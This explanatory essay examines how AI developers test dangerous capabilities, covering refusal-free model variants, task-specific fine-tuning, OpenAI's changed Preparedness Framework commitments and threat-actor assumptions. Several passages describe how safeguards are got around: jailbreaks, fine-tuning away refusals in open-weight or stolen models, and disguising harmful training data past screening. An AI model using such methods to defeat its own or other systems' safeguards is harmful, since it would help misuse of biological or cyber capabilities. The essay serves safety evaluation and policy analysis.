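# Fine-tuned and refusal-free models as a test of whether AI developers evaluated dangerous capabilities thoroughly

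## Capability tests, refusals and fine-tuning

A capability evaluation tests how capable an AI model is at a dangerous task, such as helping someone create a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This is different from testing whether the model will do the task, since a model may refuse a request it is able to fulfill. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run capability evaluations before releasing a model and publish results in a system card, the safety testing report that accompanies the release.

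Developers have tied decisions to these results through safety frameworks, which are published policies that name danger thresholds, the tests for them and the safeguards each threshold triggers. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that itself tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

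Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model counts as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

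OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. If the scores are all below those levels, the committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. It may also ask for slower checks, such as expert probing or laboratory studies.

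### What a low score can prove

Solving a task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, gave it no tools or stopped after one try. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. It also varies with the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.

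METR warns that evaluations without a dedicated elicitation effort may significantly underestimate dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when the request was written in an unusual encoding, a flaw discovered only after release. That was a failure of the model's safeguards more than a hidden skill, but in both cases testers can report only on what they tried. Strictly, a 
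finding that a model is below a threshold means that a particular team could not get it to reach the threshold with the tools and time it had.

Developers sometimes report that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not placed Astra below the threshold in August, so the later finding did not expose a mistake, but it does show that the company's judgement became firmer as testing continued.

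How much effort is enough depends partly on the threat actor, which is the kind of attacker the testers assume, with a stated budget, skill and access to the model. CSIS says the same model can create very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state programme, because each already has some of the money, materials and knowledge needed for the harmful act.

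### Refusals and filters

Two kinds of safeguard can prevent a released model from giving harmful answers. The first is refusal, where the model itself is trained to decline requests that it classes as harmful. The second is a system-level filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. The developer can switch off a filter without changing the model, whereas refusal behaviour is part of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Developers of closed models, whose weights stay with the company, often combine both safeguards with enforcement of their usage rules (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

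With the filter off, the model still refuses many requests. If the refusals are removed but the filter is on, the model writes an answer, but the filter may block it before the user sees it. With both removed, only the limits of the model's ability keep the answer from being useful. Developers rely on these layers to back each other up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a design in which, if one protection fails, the others help prevent or limit harm.

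Neither refusals nor filters erase what the model has learned. METR notes that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals, may turn up after release and expose a dangerous ability again. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists theft and misuse by a developer's own staff among the reasons to test a model before wide internal use, well ahead of any public release.

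To measure ability without either layer in the way, testers need a refusal-free variant, a version of the model that almost never refuses. Developers call it "helpful-only", "low-refusal" or "pre-mitigation". Someone may have to build it specifically for testing, so OpenAI allows for a separate variant in its capability evaluations. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) presents such tests as an estimate of the harm that an adversary with unrestricted access could do. The estimate is approximate because testers cannot be certain they have drawn out everything a model can do.

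### Five levels of elicitation

A refusal-free variant is not necessarily the most capable version of a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Testers can use it to stop a model from refusing. They can also use task-specific fine-tuning to make the model as good as possible at the dangerous task being tested. METR lists these two uses as separate techniques, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly distinguishes prompting a helpful-only model from fine-tuning for a particular capability. Prompting is more convenient because testers can use one helpful-only model to test many capabilities.

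A hypothetical question can illustrate how a test result changes with the effort testers put into eliciting a capability. OpenAI's biology tests include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Suppose one such question provides a technician's notes from a failed attempt to grow a regulated virus and asks which step went wrong. An expert has already written the correct answer. The testers put the question to the same model at five levels of elicitation.

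1. **The released product.** The testers type the question in as any customer would. A filter recognises the subject and blocks the request before the model receives it. The result is a fair record of what a customer gets, and it contains no information about whether the model could have found the fault.

2. **The model with filters off.** The question now reaches the model, which declines to discuss the virus and recommends a biosafety officer. The testers mark the answer wrong, although on some tests refusals push a score up instead of down.

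3. **A refusal-free variant.** The model reads the notes and names a step, but the wrong one. This is the first wrong answer in the series that counts as evidence about ability, because the model has tried.

4. **The refusal-free variant with good tools and many attempts.** The testers let the model search the scientific literature and check its calculations. They run the question twenty times and take the answer that comes up most often. This time it is correct.

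5. **The same variant after task-specific fine-tuning.** The testers train the model on a large collection of solved troubleshooting cases that does not include this one, then give it back its tools and its twenty attempts. It finds the fault on nearly every attempt, and it solves harder cases that defeated it at level four.

Each step up to level three removes a safeguard, and above that the testers add help. The added help does not always change the result, because a model that knows the subject well may answer correctly at level three, and one that knows little may fail even at level five. The levels also need not be taken in order, since a customer can use tools and repeated attempts with the released product while its filters and refusals are still in place.

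Level-four tools have become a larger part of testing as models have changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Such tests give little idea of what a model can do when it can run programs and correct its own errors over several hours.

Level five is harder to interpret because fine-tuning can add an ability as well as bring out one the model already had. If the solved cases teach the model some virology it had never learned, the higher score belongs to a new model, which took additional data and computing to make. That score may still be the right one for a developer to measure if it is worried about what others could make from its model.

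### Three routes to the higher levels

Outside researchers start at level one, as customers do. They can get further in three ways, each of which gives them control over different parts of the system.

A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer's computers train and run the modified copy. Customers can train the model for a specific task, and the training can also weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that modified closed models in harmful ways through such services. The developer still keeps considerable control. It can screen the training data, filter the modified model's inputs and outputs, and close the account, although reliably detecting disguised harmful data is still an unsolved problem. An outsider may therefore have a model trained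 for the task while a filter still blocks some of its answers, which matches none of the five levels exactly. OpenAI lists opening fine-tuning to users among the changes that can make an earlier capability assessment out of date.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can therefore reach all five levels without asking the developer. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that this might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models built to resist thousands of steps of such training. Developers cannot undo an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI found problems with an update to its closed model GPT-4o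 and restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The remaining route is for a developer to grant special access to chosen outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this is usually done to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. In one case, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, helpful-only variants of its models and prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off selected protections during testing. The institute was looking for weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, but the same kind of access would also allow a capability evaluation at level two, three or four. For level five, the developer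 would also have to let the outsiders train the model, or train it for them.

Developers can also withhold access from evaluators. In September 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, while Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some special access goes to customers instead of evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted users, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

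### From a higher score to a verdict on the testing

Suppose a developer tests its new open-weight model on a hundred questions like the one about the failed virus culture. The system card reports a score of 30, below the warning threshold the developer had set, and the developer releases the model on that basis. A month later, a university group fine-tunes the model on solved laboratory problems and reports a score of 60. Readers who see both scores will conclude that the developer tested its model poorly, and perhaps that it did not want to find the higher score.

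The conclusion may be right, but it depends partly on assuming that the developer should have tested at the level the university group reached. Informed people disagree about that.

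## The view that developers must fine-tune for the dangerous task before release

One answer is that developers should always test at level five. Before releasing a model, they should train a refusal-free copy of it on the dangerous task and base their safety decisions on what that copy can do. By this standard the developer in the example fell short, since it could have run the university group's training itself before publishing the weights.

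Steven Adler has argued for this standard since leaving OpenAI. He wrote in Lawfare that he led the company's work on dangerous capabilities and designed some of the industry's first evaluations of whether models could help make biological weapons.

### Why supporters want more than a general model tested

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Adler writes that companies do not do this, though people might assume they do. He says they leave out versions trained specifically to show how well a model could perform a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. A company that never makes such a version cannot know how it would score. Adler concludes that AI companies are underestimating the risks their models could pose.

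The argument depends on two premises. The first is that training on a task can raise performance beyond what testers get from prompts and tools alone. The second is that somebody besides the developer may do that training, such as a customer using a fine-tuning API or a thief with a copy of the weights. If both are true, testing only the general model measures a weaker system than the one the public may eventually face. If nobody outside the company will ever be able to train the model, the argument is much weaker.

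Supporters can also appeal to ordinary practice in machine learning. To find the most a general model can do on a task, researchers often report its score with no examples in the prompt, with a few examples, with several attempts, and after training on similar tasks. Some supporters therefore object when reviewers of company practice list training on similar tasks as a bonus, because they consider it a standard part of measuring maximum performance. At least one suspects that a developer who skips it does not want to find the model's full abilities. Developers have a good reason to leave fine-tuning out of most published scores, since customers want to know how the product will perform as they receive it, but that reason does not apply to a test of how much harm a model could do.

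Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made a harsher criticism in a comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when his team was starting work on dangerous capability tests, that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He wrote that they agreed and said they would use weaker methods for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

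Kokotajlo did not explain why weak tests would be worse than none, but the likely reason is false reassurance. A company can present a low score from a weak test as evidence that its model is safe, and may relax its safeguards because of that score. If it had run no tests, it would have to admit that it does not know how dangerous the model is.

Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist on release day, because people keep fine-tuning it and building better scaffolds for months afterwards. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have internal versions specialised for a particular field, which might outperform the general model, and that they do not seem to test these either. Testing an existing version demands much less than training a new one for every kind of danger. However, his reply does not remove the objection, and even a level-five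 score remains a lower bound.

### OpenAI's commitment in 2023

Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions. OpenAI made the commitment in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. To measure the "worst known case" in each area of risk, it said it would run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way of causing harm with the model, and mitigations are safeguards, so this is a test at level five.

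OpenAI planned to repeat the evaluations before, during and after training, running them whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently the training uses it.

At the time, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area, both with and without safeguards. If a model rated High without safeguards, the company had to strengthen its security against theft and hold back the release until safeguards reduced the rating to Medium. Testing a fine-tuned version could therefore have delayed a release if it raised the model's rating from Medium to High.

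This link to security is also the best argument for running such tests on a closed model. OpenAI used the rating without safeguards to decide how well to protect the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could train them further.

OpenAI did not state in its commitment how much training data or computing it would use, how good the data had to be, or whether it would publish the score of each fine-tuned version. A developer could therefore have met the commitment's wording with a brief training run on poor data. But OpenAI did not limit the commitment to open-weight models or to cases where fine-tuning seemed convenient.

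### The fine-tuned GPT-4o result

After reviewing OpenAI's public reports, Adler wrote that it was not clear the company was keeping this commitment. The clearest example of a fine-tuned test is in the system card for o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported how well various models could act as a laboratory assistant working through a computer. One task involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. The other two were to find a published virus genome in a public database and to order DNA.

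The only model marked as fine-tuned was GPT-4o, which was older than o1 and o3-mini. These are its results beside some of the others:

| Model | AlphaFold task | Finding the genome | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a web browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1, refusal-free | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| o3-mini, refusal-free | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, refusal-free, with a web browser | 0% | 92% | 92% |

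OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over ten attempts, although rates of 83% and 92% cannot come from exactly ten attempts. It concluded that the fine-tuned GPT-4o could occasionally complete a task but often got derailed. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the model could solve a specific biological task after fine-tuning, which is true but makes a success rate of one in ten sound better than it is.

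The result gives slight support to Adler's argument. None of the fifteen other entries in the full comparison shows a success on the AlphaFold task, so fine-tuning may have given an older model an ability that o1 and o3-mini did not show. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. OpenAI also gave no score for GPT-4o with the same tools and no fine-tuning. The version with a web browser used different software, so the difference between the two rows may have little to do with training.

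For o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI reported scores with and without refusals but no scores from versions marked as fine-tuned for the task. Critics emphasised this gap. The company had promised to look for the worst known case, and the only fine-tuned result in this comparison came from a model it had already surpassed.

OpenAI may have done more task-specific fine-tuning than it published. It wrote in the card that it had used "custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant", and custom training could mean fine-tuning of this kind. But the phrase could also describe how OpenAI made the refusal-free versions, which it trained to be helpful even when a request was unsafe. An outsider cannot tell from the phrase whether OpenAI reached level five with its newer models or stopped at level four. Adler wrote that it was "not clear" whether the company was following through, which fits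 this evidence better than a claim that it had broken its promise.

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that further fine-tuning was likely to bring out behaviour it had not seen, so it did not claim to have found the models' limits.

### The Financial Times report and the new framework

The disagreement reached a wider audience on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025; reposted by Bernie Goldbach in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that the process had become shorter and less thorough. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before launching it in 2023, but it gave some testers of its new o3 model less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

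Criddle also wrote that OpenAI had only partly kept its promise on customised models, by fine-tuning an older, less capable model. It had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. Adler told her that OpenAI deserved credit for setting such a high standard, but that the public should know if the company was not meeting it.

In response, OpenAI said there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning. It was confident that its methods were the best it could do and that it had disclosed them in its reports. It attributed the shorter schedule to greater efficiency, including automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

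The lack of an agreed recipe for fine-tuning is a real problem. Two competent teams could choose different data, train for different lengths of time and get very different scores, and neither could show that it had done enough. But the same problem existed when OpenAI made its commitment in 2023. Not having a recipe makes it harder to say how good a fine-tuned test has to be, but does little to explain why no results have been published for the newer models. OpenAI could have described the training it chose and let others criticise it.

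On 15 April, four days after Criddle's article, OpenAI published version two of its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported Adler's criticism that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote. He also said he was happy overall to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work that nobody had strictly required.

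The first models to launch under the new version were o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI judged that neither reached the High threshold in any area it tracked. The 2023 commitment was no longer in force when OpenAI released o3, the model whose hurried testing Criddle had described. The order of events does not show why OpenAI changed the text. A rewrite of that length must have begun before her article appeared.

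### Whether OpenAI dropped the requirement

For closed models, Adler's interpretation is correct. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would run evaluations on fine-tuned versions, whatever kind of release it planned. In the 2025 version, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as an elicitation method only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the weights. It does not mention that it had earlier promised such tests for the models behind ChatGPT.

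The claim is too broad if it covers open-weight models, because the new text still calls for fine-tuning them. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for dangerous tasks later in 2025.

Adler was also right to say "quietly". An appendix to the new framework lists twelve key changes, including plain reductions such as giving safety drills a lower priority and handling persuasion outside the framework. The list does not include the end of the commitment to test fine-tuned versions. In the relevant item, OpenAI wrote only that it was providing more detail on its elicitation approach and would "consider a range of techniques".

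A footnote in the 2025 text is even further from Adler's position. Under it, if OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for most fine-tuning, which might teach a model to follow a customer's format or answer in a certain tone. It is less reassuring for the specialised internal versions that concern Adler, because OpenAI would need a reason to suspect a large increase in dangerous ability, and testing the specialised version is one of the best ways to find one.

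The loss may have been smaller in practice than on paper, because OpenAI had reported so little fine-tuned testing under the old wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, complains that the framework contains very little about the evaluations and refers readers to the system cards instead. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release, but outsiders had lost a written standard to compare them with.

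### Cost

Fine-tuning for a dangerous task is expensive. People familiar with such tests told Criddle that a company has to hire outside experts, create specialised data sets, and use its own engineers and computing power. When OpenAI first announced the framework, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, welcomed the company's plan to push its models to their limits but noted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* that this was "not a fast or cheap thing to do".

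However, part of the expense is a one-time cost, because developers can reuse a set of solved virology problems to train the next model, although a more capable model may need harder ones. A company worth $300 billion, as OpenAI was when Criddle wrote, could also afford a good deal of testing. Fine-tuning still may not be the best use of a safety team's budget, since the same experts could be running laboratory studies or looking for weaknesses in the safeguards.

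A developer could save money by leaving a wide margin below the danger level. If a model scores far below that level on an easy test, fine-tuning is unlikely to close the gap, so the developer can reserve the expensive test for models that come closer. Mowshowitz recommends a similar margin for a different reason, arguing that no small team can bring out everything that internet users will eventually find in a model. He says developers should assume that others will go further and set their thresholds accordingly.

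A developer that has never fine-tuned a model for the task has little basis for choosing a margin, because the difference between ordinary and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. It could fine-tune an older model, measure the improvement, and add that much to the new model's score. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o might have served this purpose if the company had also reported a comparable score without fine-tuning. Even then, the improvement might not carry over to o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained differently, to reason through problems at length.

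Adler does not insist on the full test in every case. He writes that companies unwilling or unable to do it can still make many intermediate improvements.

### Time

A company that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure for OpenAI's shorter testing schedules. On 16 April 2025, the day after the new framework appeared, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, a careful one would not fall behind by testing for longer.

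Developers can also do much of the work before a model is finished. Experts can write the training problems months ahead, and OpenAI's 2023 plan already included evaluations during training. But the model may improve between an early test and the release. Critics had already complained to Criddle that OpenAI ran some tests on near-final versions rather than the released ones. OpenAI answered that the two were "basically identical", but a much earlier version used for fine-tuning would differ more from the released model.

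METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for the gpt-oss test and made 17 recommendations, even though OpenAI had told METR that it would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That limit excluded any improvement that required months of data collection, which may be the kind that a test of specialised biological knowledge most needs.

### The danger of making the model

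A developer that fine-tunes a refusal-free model to be as good as possible at creating biological threats may end up with a more dangerous system than the one it planned to release. An employee could misuse that system, or an intruder could steal it. Mowshowitz raises a related concern about OpenAI's rule for stopping development when a model reaches the Critical level. By then the company has already created a Critical model, which he calls dangerous to have around at all.

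Supporters of fine-tuned testing can reply that OpenAI already faces most of this risk, because it keeps refusal-free models for research that it does not release in products. A thief who stole one could fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Stealing a copy already fine-tuned for that task would save the thief some work, but the developer can limit this added risk by giving few people access, running the copy on isolated computers and deleting it after the test. The developer can also fine-tune on harmless tasks that require similar skills, although a low score would then be weaker evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task.

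The strength of this reply depends on the training data. If a developer uses published papers and ordinary laboratory problems, a capable attacker could collect similar material, so the test adds little danger. If it pays leading virologists to write down unpublished practical knowledge, the data set could be more useful to an attacker than the model. To remove that risk, the developer would have to delete the data as well as the fine-tuned copy, and then pay for the data again to test the next model.

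## The view that testing should match the access attackers will have

A developer can avoid much of this expense and danger if it fine-tunes for a dangerous task only when attackers will be able to do the same. Under this rule, testers put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic threat actor could, given the access the developer plans to offer. For a closed model, they use a refusal-free variant with good tools and many attempts (level four). For an open-weight model, they also fine-tune for the task (level five).

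The rule matches Adler's position on open-weight models but differs from it on closed models that customers cannot train. If nobody outside the company can give a closed model special training, its score after such training is weak evidence of what attackers will do with it. A developer that acts on that score might hold back a useful model, or add filters that obstruct ordinary biologists, to prevent something no attacker could do.

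### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI follows this rule in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where it wrote that its evaluations are meant to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". To do this, it runs a refusal-free variant of the model at the most capable settings, with the best scaffolds then available. It matches its effort to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release.

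These promises are softer than others in the same document. OpenAI states flatly that it does not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, but it says only that its evaluations "are intended to" approximate the attacker and that its elicitation methods "should be tailored" to the expected access. It mentions fine-tuning as an example in brackets, after "e.g." The firm commitments apply once a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI commits less firmly to the tests that decide whether it has, so a weak test could keep a model from ever triggering them.

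OpenAI also says it allows for the possibility that a test score is only a lower bound. It does not say how large this allowance is, so an outsider cannot tell whether a score just under the warning level would reassure the company.

The April 2025 text appears to be the latest version OpenAI has published. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but no new rules on elicitation.

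### What other developers promise

For closed models, Anthropic once went further than OpenAI. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, Anthropic assumed that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so it tested models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. It also promised to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, expert prompting and fine-tuning. At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This modest minimum did not include training the model for the dangerous task.

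Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework. The company now publishes Risk Reports, with some details removed. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it "aims" to have credible independent outsiders review them, which is weaker than promising to do so. A reviewer who only reads a report can criticise the elicitation but cannot find out what better elicitation would have produced. Anthropic says version 3.1, released in April, did not significantly change the substance.

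To match an attacker's access, a developer must first decide who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as they stood in April 2026. These are some of them:

| Developer | Biological and chemical threats | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None described |
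| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill, up to well-resourced groups of high skill | Expert teams, as a benchmark for time and cost |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | Professional hackers |
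| xAI | None described | None described |

Magic, a small developer of coding models, gives testers the most detailed description of an attacker, specifying a hacker's level of education, period of time and budget. Meta gives no such figures, but it says that it models competent adversaries suited to the particular deployment and considers their money, computing power, materials and laboratories. Microsoft similarly says that testers should extrapolate to the resources available to attackers. Four developers, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, have policies that describe no attacker for either kind of threat, so a promise from them to match a realistic attacker would not determine how much elicitation is enough.

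Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published descriptions of this kind. The rule requires the most testing from these companies because they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of safety frameworks, but describes what developers have written about it as "intentions". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similarly loose commitments across whole policies. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word.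 The grades apply to written commitments, so a company may test more carefully than its policy requires.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law includes the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is large enough to be covered, but it does not require developers to fine-tune a model when they test it.

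Fining a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to write the policy loosely. For example, a developer might promise to "consider a range of techniques", which would be hard to violate, instead of promising to fine-tune every model for each dangerous task, which it could easily fail to do and which outsiders could check.

It is also uncertain whether California could enforce OpenAI's wording on fine-tuning. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how the company complies with the California law and the European rules (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could argue that fine-tuning before an open-weight release is one of those practices.

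New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, also relies on published policies and disclosure. Zhang concludes that governments have so far mostly required developers to be open about their testing, without prescribing technical methods.

The European Union comes closer to requiring tests to match attackers' access. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories commit to matching the ability of attackers in their own risk scenarios to draw out a model's capabilities. The Code lists fine-tuning as a suitable technique, along with better prompts, scaffolds and more computing during the test. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they have searched for such evaluators and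 found none.

This is the firmest of the elicitation clauses, but it leaves the developer considerable discretion. Signing is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. A signatory also writes its own risk scenarios, which gives it much influence over which attacker's access its testing must match. If it plausibly assumes an attacker who cannot train the model, it can omit task-specific fine-tuning.

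### One model, three kinds of access

Suppose a developer sets a warning level of 50 on its hundred laboratory questions. A refusal-free variant with good tools scores 30, and the model scores 60 after task-specific fine-tuning. Under the access-matching rule, the developer's decision depends on how it plans to release the model.

If the developer sells a closed model that customers cannot train, the relevant score is 30, and the developer can release the model without the stronger safeguards. The test still leaves out the refusals that customers would have to overcome, in case somebody finds an effective jailbreak after release.

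OpenAI assesses safeguards separately, in a Safeguards Report on models that have crossed a capability threshold. If it let refusals lower the capability score, a dangerous model might never reach that assessment. OpenAI would then be relying on the refusals without having checked how well they withstand an attack.

Customers can also build elaborate scaffolds around a closed model and pay for many attempts, so testers need to do the same. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect the time and money an attacker would have. Zhang also cites UK AISI work in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they could generate more text. Earlier tests had allowed too little text, and so had underestimated what an attacker could achieve by paying for more.

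Now suppose the developer adds a fine-tuning API. Customers may be able to raise the score from 30 towards 60, though perhaps not all the way, because the service limits their training methods and the developer may reject suspicious data. The developer can measure how far the score rises by training the model through its own service, with the same settings and amounts of data that customers are allowed. It should run this test with the screening of training data switched off, because an attacker may disguise harmful examples, and separately measure how many disguised examples the screening catches. If the model scores 55, it needs the stronger safeguards, even though it did not need them without the API.

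OpenAI says that opening fine-tuning to customers can call for a new assessment, but it does not say that the assessment has to include fine-tuning. Its general instruction to match testing to expected access would require fine-tuning, but its only example concerns released weights. A company under pressure to launch could use that example to justify testing without fine-tuning.

Some customers may get more access than others. According to CNA, OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber within weeks from its first vetted users to all approved customers in its programme for authorised security work. OpenAI's framework allows it to argue that people given access to a model will not misuse it. That argument concerns safeguards, so the developer still needs to test the version those customers receive, in case an attacker deceives the people who check applications or takes over an approved account.

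A developer that plans to publish the weights has to use the score of 60. It cannot rely on filters or on closing accounts after publication, so it has to withhold the weights or make the model less capable at the dangerous task and test it again. The score may also be too low a few years later, because anyone who has kept a copy of the model can combine it with better scaffolds and training data as they appear. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds "presently available", which suits a closed model that the company can test again and withdraw. For an open-weight model, the developer has to leave a margin for improvements that it cannot yet test.

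### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can do everything that the user of an open-weight model can. Under the access-matching rule, whether a closed model should be tested like an open-weight one therefore depends on whether the developer considers theft realistic.

Zhang quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's framework that gives a reason to discount theft in the case of biological weapons. According to DeepMind, the groups that would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources, and they are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the third of five classes of attacker defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. If this is right, a group able to steal the model is less likely to need its help.

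The argument's weakness is that thieves do not have to use the model themselves. A crime syndicate could sell it to a smaller group, or an insider could post it online. People with little hacking skill could then get the weights and hire someone to fine-tune them.

Applying the rule to theft is also circular. Developers decide how well to guard a model partly from its test results, but under access matching, the choice of test depends on how well they guard the weights. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required protection against theft by non-state attackers for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. A developer that assumes nobody will steal its model measures a score of 30 and adopts security suited to that score, which makes it easier to steal a model that can reach 60.

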